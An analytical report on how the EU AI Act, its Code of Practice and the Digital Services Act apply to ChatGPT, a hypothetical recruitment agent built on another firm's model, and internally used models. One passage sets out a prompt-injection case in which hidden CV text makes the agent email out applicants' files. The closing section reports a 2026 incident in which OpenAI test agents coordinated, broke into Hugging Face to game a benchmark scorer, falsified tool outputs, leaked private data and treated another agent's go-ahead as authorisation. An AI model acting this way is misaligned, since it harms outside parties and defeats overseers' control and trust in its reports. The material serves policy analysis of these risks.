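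A system can be high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or grading students. ChatGPT can do both, but Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This definition is hard to apply when a provider describes its chatbot as useful for almost anything.

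Mayer Brown's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. To avoid that classification, OpenAI would have to explicitly rule out uses such as ranking job applicants, and its other materials would have to be consistent with that. A ban in the terms of use would be weak evidence if an advertisement showed a recruiter comparing CVs in ChatGPT.

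A provider can object that failing to exclude a use is different from intending it. The draft guidelines also give providers a reason to add a standard exclusion to their terms, even if customers continue the excluded use. But a company that profits from advertising a chatbot for every task would struggle to argue that it never intended a particular one. The guidelines were still a draft when Mayer Brown described them on 30 July 2026, and even a final version will not bind the courts.

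If ChatGPT did become high-risk, OpenAI would have to run a risk management process for the whole product, including its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Products already on the market in December 2027 would have to comply only after a significant design change, but providers redesign chatbots so often that this exemption would probably not last long. If OpenAI excludes recruitment from ChatGPT's intended uses and an employer uses it for recruitment anyway, some of the responsibility can move to the employer.

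### What the Code covers in the provider's own products

A chatbot that is not high-risk can still fall within the assessment of its model. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and those that provide or deploy AI systems built on their own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. OpenAI therefore has to look at how its model behaves in ChatGPT, with its instructions, web search and stored memories, as well as in a test environment.

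The monitoring has to establish whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, incident report forms, rewards for finding faults and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI learned from early usage and user feedback that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, and a provider gets this kind of information most easily from its own product. When another company runs the chatbot, the model's developer may see only the traffic through its API.

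Under Measure 7.1, a signatory must specify in its Model Report how it intends the model to operate, which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The signatory must also supply the system prompt. The GPT-4o episode shows why a regulator would want to see the prompt, since OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt, which it could introduce within hours and without retraining.

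The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but one model may have a different prompt in each product, and API customers write their own. The Model Report must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. Including the prompts of all the main products would therefore be sensible, although the Code doesn't expressly require it. A provider may change its prompt often, but it needs to update the report only if the change is material.

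The Code does not cover product decisions that have no bearing on systemic risk, such as subscription prices, screen layout and the choice of voices. Many other decisions could fall inside or outside it. Long-term memory is a convenience for most users, but it could also help a model manipulate somebody it has talked to for months. A feature that encourages lonely users to keep chatting may harm mental health, but a provider could argue that this harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out of its assessment. Age checks are mostly outside the Code too, because none of the four risks that every signatory must assess is specific to children.

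### Who supervises a company that provides both

Only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Article 75 makes an exception to this national supervision for systems like ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus rewrote that article's first paragraph and added new articles after it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the changes took effect on 2 August 2026.

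| Question | Original Article 75 | Article 75 since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI Office's role? | It has powers to monitor and supervise the system | It alone supervises the system and enforces the rules |
| Who must have developed the model and the system? | The same provider | The same provider, or providers in the same undertaking |
| Are very large online platforms and search engines included? | Not mentioned | Yes, if an AI system is part of one or is one itself, whoever developed the model |
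| Are there exceptions? | None in the first paragraph | Yes, for some systems developed by the model's provider or its group |
| Who supervises deployers? | Not specified | The AI Office if the deployer is the provider or in its group, otherwise national authorities |
| How does the AI Office investigate? | With the general powers of a market surveillance authority | With the same powers, plus detailed rules in Articles 75a to 75d |

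The exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure, some systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI for the administration of justice. They apply when the AI Office has authority because one company or group developed both the model and the system. The regulation doesn't repeat these exceptions for very large platforms and search engines.

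The extension to a whole undertaking, meaning a group of companies, could matter for OpenAI. OpenAI Ireland Limited publishes the service's European user numbers, while an American company in the same group develops the models. If the Irish company were legally the provider of ChatGPT, a lawyer could have argued under the old text that the model and the system had different providers, but the extension rules out that argument.

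A national authority that suspects ChatGPT infringes the Act can still send the AI Office a reasoned request asking it to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. A business that only uses ChatGPT generally remains under national supervision. So if an employer misuses the chatbot, a national authority may have to deal with the employer while the AI Office deals with OpenAI.

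Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office enter business premises in the Union, examine records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. They also let it accept binding commitments, fine the company and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. The Act's enforcement articles for models provide for information requests and evaluations, but not inspections of premises. The AI Office can therefore investigate ChatGPT as a system in ways it can't investigate the model alone.

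The AI Office can probably use what it finds in either role. Under Article 75a(8), it may use information from such an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the duties of model providers. If the AI Office inspected ChatGPT and found that a new function had undermined the model's safeguards, it could presumably follow this up under Article 55. The new article gives the AI Office a fuller view of a model inside its developer's own product, but it does not add to what OpenAI itself must assess.

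### Models that a company uses only internally

A company can also use a model without offering it to anyone. The last of the European Commission's nine examples treats even this as placing the model on the market in some cases. Under the exception in recital 97, model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

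Both conditions must hold for the exception to apply. Suppose OpenAI had an unreleased model that only its staff could use. If the model summarised meeting minutes, the exception would probably apply. If it checked every ChatGPT conversation for dangerous requests, it could be essential to a service for third parties, in which case the exception would not apply. If it screened job applicants in Dublin, it would affect their rights, so the exception would not apply.

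But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk should *always* be subject to the relevant obligations, given their potential for serious harm. This could mean that the exception never applies to such models or, more narrowly, that the "relevant obligations" are only those that apply to a model already on the market. The narrower reading fits the articles better, since they cover only models placed on the market, but it makes the word "always" nearly redundant.

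The Commission's example of internal use also stretches the text. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it in any ordinary sense. The Guidelines cover ChatGPT simply by applying this definition, but they need the recital to cover internal use, so a court challenge on that point would have better prospects.

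The Act is broader for AI systems than for general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) lists this as one of four possible routes by which the Act could cover a company's internal systems. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all. A laboratory's research agent could be an AI system under the Act while the duties for its model remain in dispute. AI systems carry few duties unless their use is high-risk, so the dispute about the model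 matters more.

#### Agents for a laboratory's own research

AI companies increasingly use agents to write code, run experiments and help train their next models. How the EU's rules apply to these agents depends on the model they run on.

| The agents run on | Do the model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The model that also powers the company's public chatbot | Yes, because the model is on the market and the duties cover its whole life |
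| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Probably, because the Commission treats both versions as one model |
| A new model that the company will release later | Some duties begin before release, but it is unclear how far they cover internal use |
| A new model that the company will never release | Disputed |

The Code already covers internal use when the model is on the market. In its Model Report, a signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The monitoring rule in Measure 3.5 also applies to systems the signatory deploys, which would include research agents.

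A company may use a new model internally long before releasing it. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Yet the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from then on. The most workable reading is that testing an unfinished model is exempt from the general rules, but a provider that plans to release the model must manage its systemic risks during development.

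For a model that will never be released, the first question is whether the agents' work is essential to a product for third parties. If the agents only suggest experiments that researchers could have designed themselves, their work is hardly essential. If they write most of the training software for the company's next commercial model, the case that their work is essential is much stronger, because the company could not build that model in the same way without them. A company could reply that its customers receive only the finished model, and that research tools are too remote from it. The Guidelines do not specify how direct the connection must be.

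The company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the Act generally applies to internal use unless this exemption covers it. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow, so a general-purpose model that runs experiments and also handles staff contracts would not qualify. A model reserved for research might, though it is debatable whether preparing a commercial product is scientific research.

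California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. As Pistillo points out, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. If the AI Act did cover internally used models, signatories would have to test them for the ability to automate AI research. This would matter in practice because the models that automate AI research are often internal.

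### How the Digital Services Act counts ChatGPT's users

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission can designate an individual product, either an online platform or a search engine, as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designation brings extra duties. The provider calculates the average over six months and publishes it.

ChatGPT easily passed the threshold, with an average of 159 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026 (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the latest average, for the six months to 30 September 2026, at about 185.6 million, more than four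 times the threshold. The designation is in force, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

OpenAI's figure covers "ChatGPT search", its online search features, so ChatGPT as a whole probably has more users. The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT without limiting it to search. It is therefore not obvious how the duties will apply to a conversation in which the chatbot doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

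The DSA counts users of a service, whichever models run in it, while the AI Act's criteria concern users of one model across all services. If OpenAI replaced every model in ChatGPT, the DSA figure would stay the same, but the old models would lose most of their users. The figure excludes people who use OpenAI's models through another company's app. It also doesn't separate businesses from other users, so it can't show whether a model meets the AI Act's presumption of 10,000 business users. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything but DSA compliance.

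Article 34 of the DSA covers many product choices that the Code leaves out. A very large service must assess systemic risks from its design, functioning and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must do so at least once a year and before it introduces functions that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks need not be specific to leading capabilities. Once the duties apply, OpenAI could not exclude a feature that makes users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT from its assessment simply because a weaker chatbot could have the same effect.

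The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a model is embedded in a service covered by the DSA's risk-management rules. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, the corresponding AI Act duties should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control and help with biological weapons are hard to fit into the DSA's categories, so OpenAI would still have to assess them under Article 55 of the AI Act. Manipulation is more likely to fall under both laws. The presumption relates to the model as part of ChatGPT and would not obviously extend to its use through the API.

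The Digital Omnibus follows the same approach for AI systems. Its recitals make the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system in a very large service, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Under the recitals, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without OpenAI's consent, the Commission could not use a finding about ChatGPT's design from a DSA investigation as evidence in a case about the model, even though it enforces both laws.

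## A recruitment tool built on another company's model

OpenAI develops the models in ChatGPT and also runs the product, so it can study the two together. When one company supplies the model and another builds the product, the Act divides the duties between them, and each company knows things the other doesn't. A hypothetical example shows how this works.

Company A is an American developer that has signed the Code. It trained a language model using 5 × 10^25 operations and released it in Europe in early 2026. The model has 100 billion active parameters and counts as a model with systemic risk because of its training compute. Company B, a German software firm, pays for access to the model through A's API and builds an agent on it that screens job applicants. The agent reads CVs, looks up applicants' published work on the web, ranks them, and emails invitations and rejections. Employer C,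 a German retail chain, buys the agent and uses it under B's brand.

A is the model's provider, B is the system's provider (and a downstream provider), and C is the deployer. The Commission supervises A, while B and C generally answer to the Federal Network Agency, which Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes as Germany's central authority for the AI Act.

### What A has to tell B

Annex XII lists the minimum information that A must give B under Article 53(1)(b). Annex XI is a separate list for the documentation that A keeps for the authorities.

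| Information | For B (Annex XII) | For the authorities (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, licence, release date and distribution methods | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| How the model can interact with outside hardware or software | Yes | Not listed |
| Technical means needed for integration, such as instructions and tools | Yes | Yes |
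| Training data | Type, origin and curation | Also quantity, selection and methods for detecting bias |
| Training compute and energy use | Not listed | Yes |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing | Not listed | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| System architecture | Not listed | Yes, for models with systemic risk, "where applicable" |

The minimum list in Annex XII gives B less than it needs. B ranks job applicants, so it wants to know whether the model treats identical CVs differently when the name changes, but the list doesn't include evaluation results or methods for detecting bias. B can argue that Article 53(1)(b) requires more than the list, because the information must be enough for B to meet its own duties. A can reply that the same article protects its trade secrets.

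If A refuses, B can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission notes in its Guidelines that downstream providers have this right under Article 89(2) if they give reasons. The threat of a complaint is useful, but a small firm may hesitate to use it against the supplier its product depends on.

### Whether A has to consider job applicants

A must also assess and mitigate its model's systemic risks under Article 55. Samwald and colleagues include non-discrimination among the Code's examples of what may be at risk, but A still has to decide whether unfair hiring is a *systemic* risk of its model.

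A fault in one recruitment tool would hardly be a systemic risk. But suppose 40 companies, including B, build such tools on A's model, each tool screens 250,000 applications a year, and the model ranks 1% of applications too low because of some irrelevant trait. The fault then affects 100,000 applications a year, of which only 2,500 appear in B's records. People who apply to several employers may be affected each time. Only A supplies all 40 companies, so it is best placed to look for the common cause, although it probably never learns who got the jobs.

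A could still argue, as a provider could about sycophancy, that biased ranking is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the AI Office accepted that, A could leave hiring out of its assessment, and only B would have a clear duty under the Act to test for discrimination.

### B's duties as provider of a high-risk system

Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* explains that a listed system can avoid the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already finished. B's agent does neither. It also profiles people, and Article 6(3) rules out the exceptions for any listed system that does so.

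B can't avoid high-risk classification by having a recruiter approve each ranking either. According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Legal 500 still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November 2026, so this could change. But it fits the Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than exempting systems that have it.

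As the provider of a high-risk system, B has to:

- run a risk management process over the product's whole life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights;
- use suitable data for training and testing, and check it for bias;
- keep technical documentation, and design the agent to record its activity in logs;
- give C instructions for use, and design the agent so that people can oversee it;
- make the agent accurate and robust enough, and protect it against attacks;
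- assess whether the agent meets these requirements, which B can do itself for a recruitment tool, and register it in an EU database;
- monitor the agent after launch and report serious incidents.

The risk management process must cover misuse that B can reasonably foresee. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines such misuse to include the results of "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". B therefore has to consider what might happen if an applicant's AI agent writes to the recruitment agent. Article 72 also requires monitoring after launch to analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant. These provisions are more explicit about interaction than anything in Article 55, but they bind B and concern B's product.

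### C's duties as deployer

C must follow B's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. It must make sure that any input data it controls, such as the job description the agent compares applicants against, is relevant. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If C notices a serious incident, it must immediately inform B and then the authorities.

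C is a private retailer, so it doesn't need to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, but a public hospital would have to complete one before using the same agent.

C can also become a provider, because Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. Suppose B designed the agent to send rejections only after a recruiter approves them, and C's technicians remove the approval step. If B's original assessment didn't foresee the change and the agent no longer meets the requirements for human oversight, C has made a substantial modification and takes over the provider's duties. B would have to cooperate with C and give it the necessary information.

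### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties of B and C were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the Omnibus postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone A's duties.

| Company | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Give B information about the model (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
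| A | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| B and C | Avoid prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| B and C | Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| B | Make the agent tell applicants that it is an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| B | Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
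| C | Meet the duties of deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| A and B | Agree in writing on information and technical access (Article 25(4)) | 2 December 2027 |

The prohibitions could already affect the agent's design. If B added video interviews and scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec apply to this kind of tool. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies now only have to take measures that support AI literacy. Legal 500 describes the earlier wording, which required them to ensure an adequate level.

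The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until December 2027, A is the only company in the example that the AI Act requires to assess risks, even though it is the furthest from the applicants and may conclude that hiring is outside its assessment. EU data protection and anti-discrimination laws already apply to B and C, so applicants have some protection.

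The same regulation makes early testing for bias easier. Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group may require data about applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts heavily. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases with strict safeguards. The new regulation extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. A could therefore test its model with such data where strictly necessary, but it does not have to.

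Mayer Brown describes an exemption for older systems without significant design changes, so B might never have to meet the high-risk requirements for the version it sells today. But when A retires the model that B's agent runs on and B has to move the agent to a successor, the authorities could well regard the switch as a significant change, even if B changes nothing else.

### Whether B becomes the provider of a model

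B may train A's model further on past applications so that the agent learns what recruiters look for. The Commission's indicator that this makes B a model provider is that the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

A used 5 × 10^25 operations, so B's modification would have to exceed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Suppose B trains all 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of past applications. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^19 operations.

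| Step | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| The one-third line for A's model | 1.7 × 10^25 | 100% |
| B's fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | About 1 in 280,000 |
| The same, with practice CVs that A's model writes for B | 2.6 × 10^20 | About 1 in 64,000 |
| Adding tools, instructions and scaffolding | 0 | None |

The third row assumes that A's model writes a billion tokens of practice CVs and that B keeps the best tenth for training. All billion tokens count towards the threshold because the Guidelines include discarded text, but B is still far below it. To cross it, B would have to train the model on about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

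B may not know A's training compute, since Annex XII doesn't require A to disclose it. If B can't estimate it either, and the original model has systemic risk, the Guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is stricter than the threshold based on A's actual compute, but it is still about 55,000 times the compute B used for fine-tuning.

The European Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification of A's model did meet it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, but it could limit its Article 53 documentation to the modification.

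When B fine-tunes the model through A's API, the weights stay on A's computers. The Guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model, so B might not count as the modifier, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

Compute is a weak measure of what B has changed. Without any training, B gave a text-writing model a mailbox, a web browser and influence over people's careers. Such changes to a model's affordances can affect harm more than fine-tuning, but they add nothing to the compute total. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could in theory find that new tools had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That would be a surprising use of the Guidelines, which explain the threshold entirely in terms of training and data.

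The Guidelines make a company responsible for a large modification partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification changes the systemic risk. This suggests that A, as the original provider, should foresee the effects of smaller, more ordinary modifications, at least in broad terms. Measure 5.1 of the Code supports this reading, since it requires safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.

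In one situation, B could become the provider of A's model without modifying it. The European Commission would treat B as the provider if A had supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the Union, but B still built it into a product for the European market. B should therefore check A's terms for such an exclusion before it starts.

### What A learns about B's product

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, A must explain in its Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and integrate it into AI systems. Under Measure 10.1, A must also keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", in case the AI Office requests it.

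A might write in the Model Report that it expects recruitment tools to leave rejections to a person but doesn't know how many do. This is useful to a regulator because it reveals an assumption that may be false. If B's agent sends rejections on its own, the assumption is wrong for at least one product. But A has to correct its report only if the error is material and A knows about it.

Measure 10.1 borrows much of its wording from Annex XI, which requires a description of how software components "build or feed into each other". Annex XI calls this the system architecture but does not specify whose system it means, so a developer could read it as covering only its own products. The Code expressly refers to AI systems that integrate the model, which include B's agent, but it limits the duty to what A knows. Annex XI has no such express limit.

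Nothing in the Act gives B a general duty to tell A how it uses the model. Article 53(1)(b) requires A to give information to B, which passes it on to C in the instructions for use. C reports problems to B, and B reports serious incidents to the authorities, but B does not have to report them to A. The Code's recitals (Samwald et al.) encourage cooperation with downstream providers and mention agreements to share information, but B has not signed the Code.

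A may still learn from its own servers how the model is being used. Calls to an API usually contain the customer's instructions to the model and a list of the available tools, so A may hold text showing that the model ranks job applicants and can send emails. Whether A may analyse that text depends on its contract with B and on data protection law.

Limiting the duty to what A knows gives A a reason not to ask customers about their products. If A required every customer to describe its product, it would have more to document and more grounds for updating its Model Report. The Code reduces this problem because it requires monitoring to be "appropriate", and signatories have agreed to read their commitments in light of the Code's aim. A signatory would have trouble defending to the AI Office a deliberate choice not to learn how customers use its model, but it might be able to defend simply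 asking them few questions.

### When the agent is not high-risk

Suppose B sells C a second agent, built on the same model, that orders office supplies. It has a mailbox, a browser and a company credit card. Ordering office supplies is not a sensitive use under Annex III, so the Act does not require B to assess this agent's risks, although the agent may be able to do more damage than the recruitment tool.

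Article 25 helps by assigning responsibility when somebody changes what the agent is for. If C tells the purchasing agent to sort job applications, C turns it into a high-risk system and becomes its provider. But C may not get the information it needs. B would normally have to help C, unless B has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. C, a retailer, would then have a provider's duties for software it did not build and can't inspect.

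According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines on high-risk systems would have the Commission assess linked agents as a whole when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. B could not split the recruitment tool into one agent that summarises CVs, another that scores the summaries and a third that writes the emails, and then claim that none of them selects applicants. The principle would not make the purchasing agent high-risk, because no part of it serves a high-risk purpose.

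B's duty to report serious incidents and the duty to make a written agreement with A also apply only to high-risk systems. For the purchasing agent, only A's own duties under Article 55 remain. A must report serious incidents involving its model whatever class the product is in, but it can only report incidents it hears about. Measure 9.1 of the Code requires A to make reporting easier for downstream providers and users by telling them about any direct reporting channels, but it doesn't require B to report anything.

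### When A has published the weights

If A had offered its model for download, B could run it on its own servers. A would see one more download but would not know whether it came from a recruitment firm, a student or an automated program. It would not see B's instructions, tools or fine-tuning. A's description of integrations under Measure 10.1 could therefore be nearly empty without breaching the Code.

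Because its model has systemic risk, A still has to provide the information in Annex XII after publishing the weights. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement with B, but not when the component is a general-purpose model. This seems hard to apply in practice, since A can't sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of. B could perhaps rely on the licence and the published documentation, but these are the same for every user.

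A could search for products that use its model. The Code's examples of monitoring include software repositories and social media. From December 2027, A could also look up recruitment tools in the EU database of high-risk systems. But providers registering there don't have to name the model inside their product, and the many agents that are not high-risk won't appear.

The licence is a more promising route. A could allow commercial use only on condition that companies describe their products to A and report incidents. Such a condition would probably disqualify a smaller model from the open-source exemptions, because the Commission accepts few restrictions in an open-source licence. A's model doesn't have those exemptions anyway. But the licence only works if companies comply with it, because A can't tell who has ignored the reporting clause and can't switch off a copy on somebody else's server.

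A can learn the most about how customers use its model before it publishes the weights. The staged access in Measure 5.1 can include withholding the parameters at first. If A offered the model through its API for six months, it could see which tools customers connect and use those setups in its tests, as the Code's rules on matching expected use require. This knowledge would go out of date after publication, but A could at least use evidence from real products to decide whether to publish.

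### When the harm comes from both companies' choices

Some harms require decisions by both the model's provider, A, and the company that built the recruitment tool, B. Suppose an applicant hides a line of white text in a CV, telling the software to email the other applicants' files to an outside address. A had tested for this kind of attack, called prompt injection, and found that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.5% of attempts. A considered this acceptable because in a chatbot the result is usually just a strange answer. B gave the agent a mailbox and access to all the files, which seemed reasonable because the model rarely followed hidden instructions.

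If the agents that B sells read 400,000 CVs a year and 2,000 of them contain such an instruction, the agents will leak files about ten times. Neither A's error rate nor B's mailbox alone would have caused the leaks. To predict the leaks, somebody has to combine A's test result with B's design and the number of attacks.

From December 2027, B has the clearest duty to do this calculation, since it must protect a high-risk system against attacks. Article 25(4) is the most useful provision here. It requires a written agreement covering the information B needs to comply, which should help B obtain A's error rate. But it provides information only to B. A doesn't learn about the mailbox, so it can't tell that its assumption about strange answers is wrong for B's product. Ten leaks are not a systemic risk, but the same weakness in thousands of agents could become one, and A would have been the company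 to spot it.

Incident reporting starts only after damage has occurred. A leak of applicants' files may count as a serious incident if it infringes EU rules that protect fundamental rights. C would tell B, and B would report the leak to the national authority, which must notify the Commission under Article 73. The AI Office could then warn A, and signatories must take such information into account when they identify risks. The information passes through two public bodies before it can reach A, and it excludes attacks that nearly succeeded, which B has no duty to report to anyone.

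A's own incident report must include an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that led to the model's output. A may still have those inputs if B uses the model through an API, but if B runs downloaded weights, only B has them, and A needs B's cooperation to explain what happened.

A contract between A and B could require B to tell A when it gives the agent a new tool, and to report failed attacks. It could also require A to share test results and to warn B before changing the model. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec advise employers to renegotiate their contracts with suppliers, which would help C to get information from B. B has less bargaining power with A, because a small customer usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms. The regulator also can't enforce private promises, and both companies may prefer to keep their methods secret.

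The warning matters because A can change the model. If A released an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, B's agent might start to favour flattering cover letters overnight, although B had changed nothing. Read literally, Article 25 makes a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, so A could become responsible for B's recruitment tool. But the drafters probably had importers and deployers in mind, and A would argue that it changed a model, not B's system. It would be safer for B to insist on a fixed version of the model and test each new version before switching. Article 25(4) lets the AI Office recommend voluntary template terms for contracts between companies like A and B, which could cover notice of updates and reports from B to A.

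## The Hugging Face incident and interaction between AI agents

The recruitment agent in the last example worked alone. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

### What the agents did

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published its own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment and examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

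OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. From 8 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. Some of them found a way to leave messages for others on a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents involved were only a few per cent of those launched.

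Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They worked out the hidden codes within hours, but assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

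The agents divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The researchers conclude that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison, so this conclusion is based on observation rather than an experiment.

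Contact with other agents also changed what individual agents would do. In one run that OpenAI describes, an agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no power to authorise anything. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

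The evidence has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had falsified, though only in small tests. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. The researchers did not check OpenAI's own report, so the two accounts are only partly independent.

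### Which models were involved

The main model was Internal Model 1, which OpenAI had developed for research and did not intend to release. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. That share still mattered because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

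OpenAI had not placed Internal Model 1 on the EU market in any ordinary sense. GPT-5.6 Sol probably was on the market, because OpenAI describes only Internal Model 1 as internal and normally offers its main models in Europe. Neither account confirms this.

If both models came from the same large pre-training run, Internal Model 1 would legally be an unreleased version of a model OpenAI already sold. If they came from separate runs, OpenAI's duties for Internal Model 1 would depend on the disputed rules about internal use. OpenAI has not disclosed which is the case.

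### Copies, sister models and other companies' models

A model can interact with copies of itself, with other models from the same provider, or with models from other providers.

| Interaction between | Example | Part of the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | A hundred coding agents share a company's servers | Yes, this was most of the activity |
| Different models from one provider | A large model hands simple jobs to a cheaper one | Yes, between Internal Model 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
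| Models from different providers | An applicant's assistant writes to a recruitment agent | Neither account describes any |

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses. If a message from a peer gets one copy to ignore its instructions, the same message will probably work on many others, so using a group of copies offers little protection. Different models from one provider may react differently, but a cautious model may take instructions from a less cautious one. When the models come from different companies, neither company can see both sides of the exchange.

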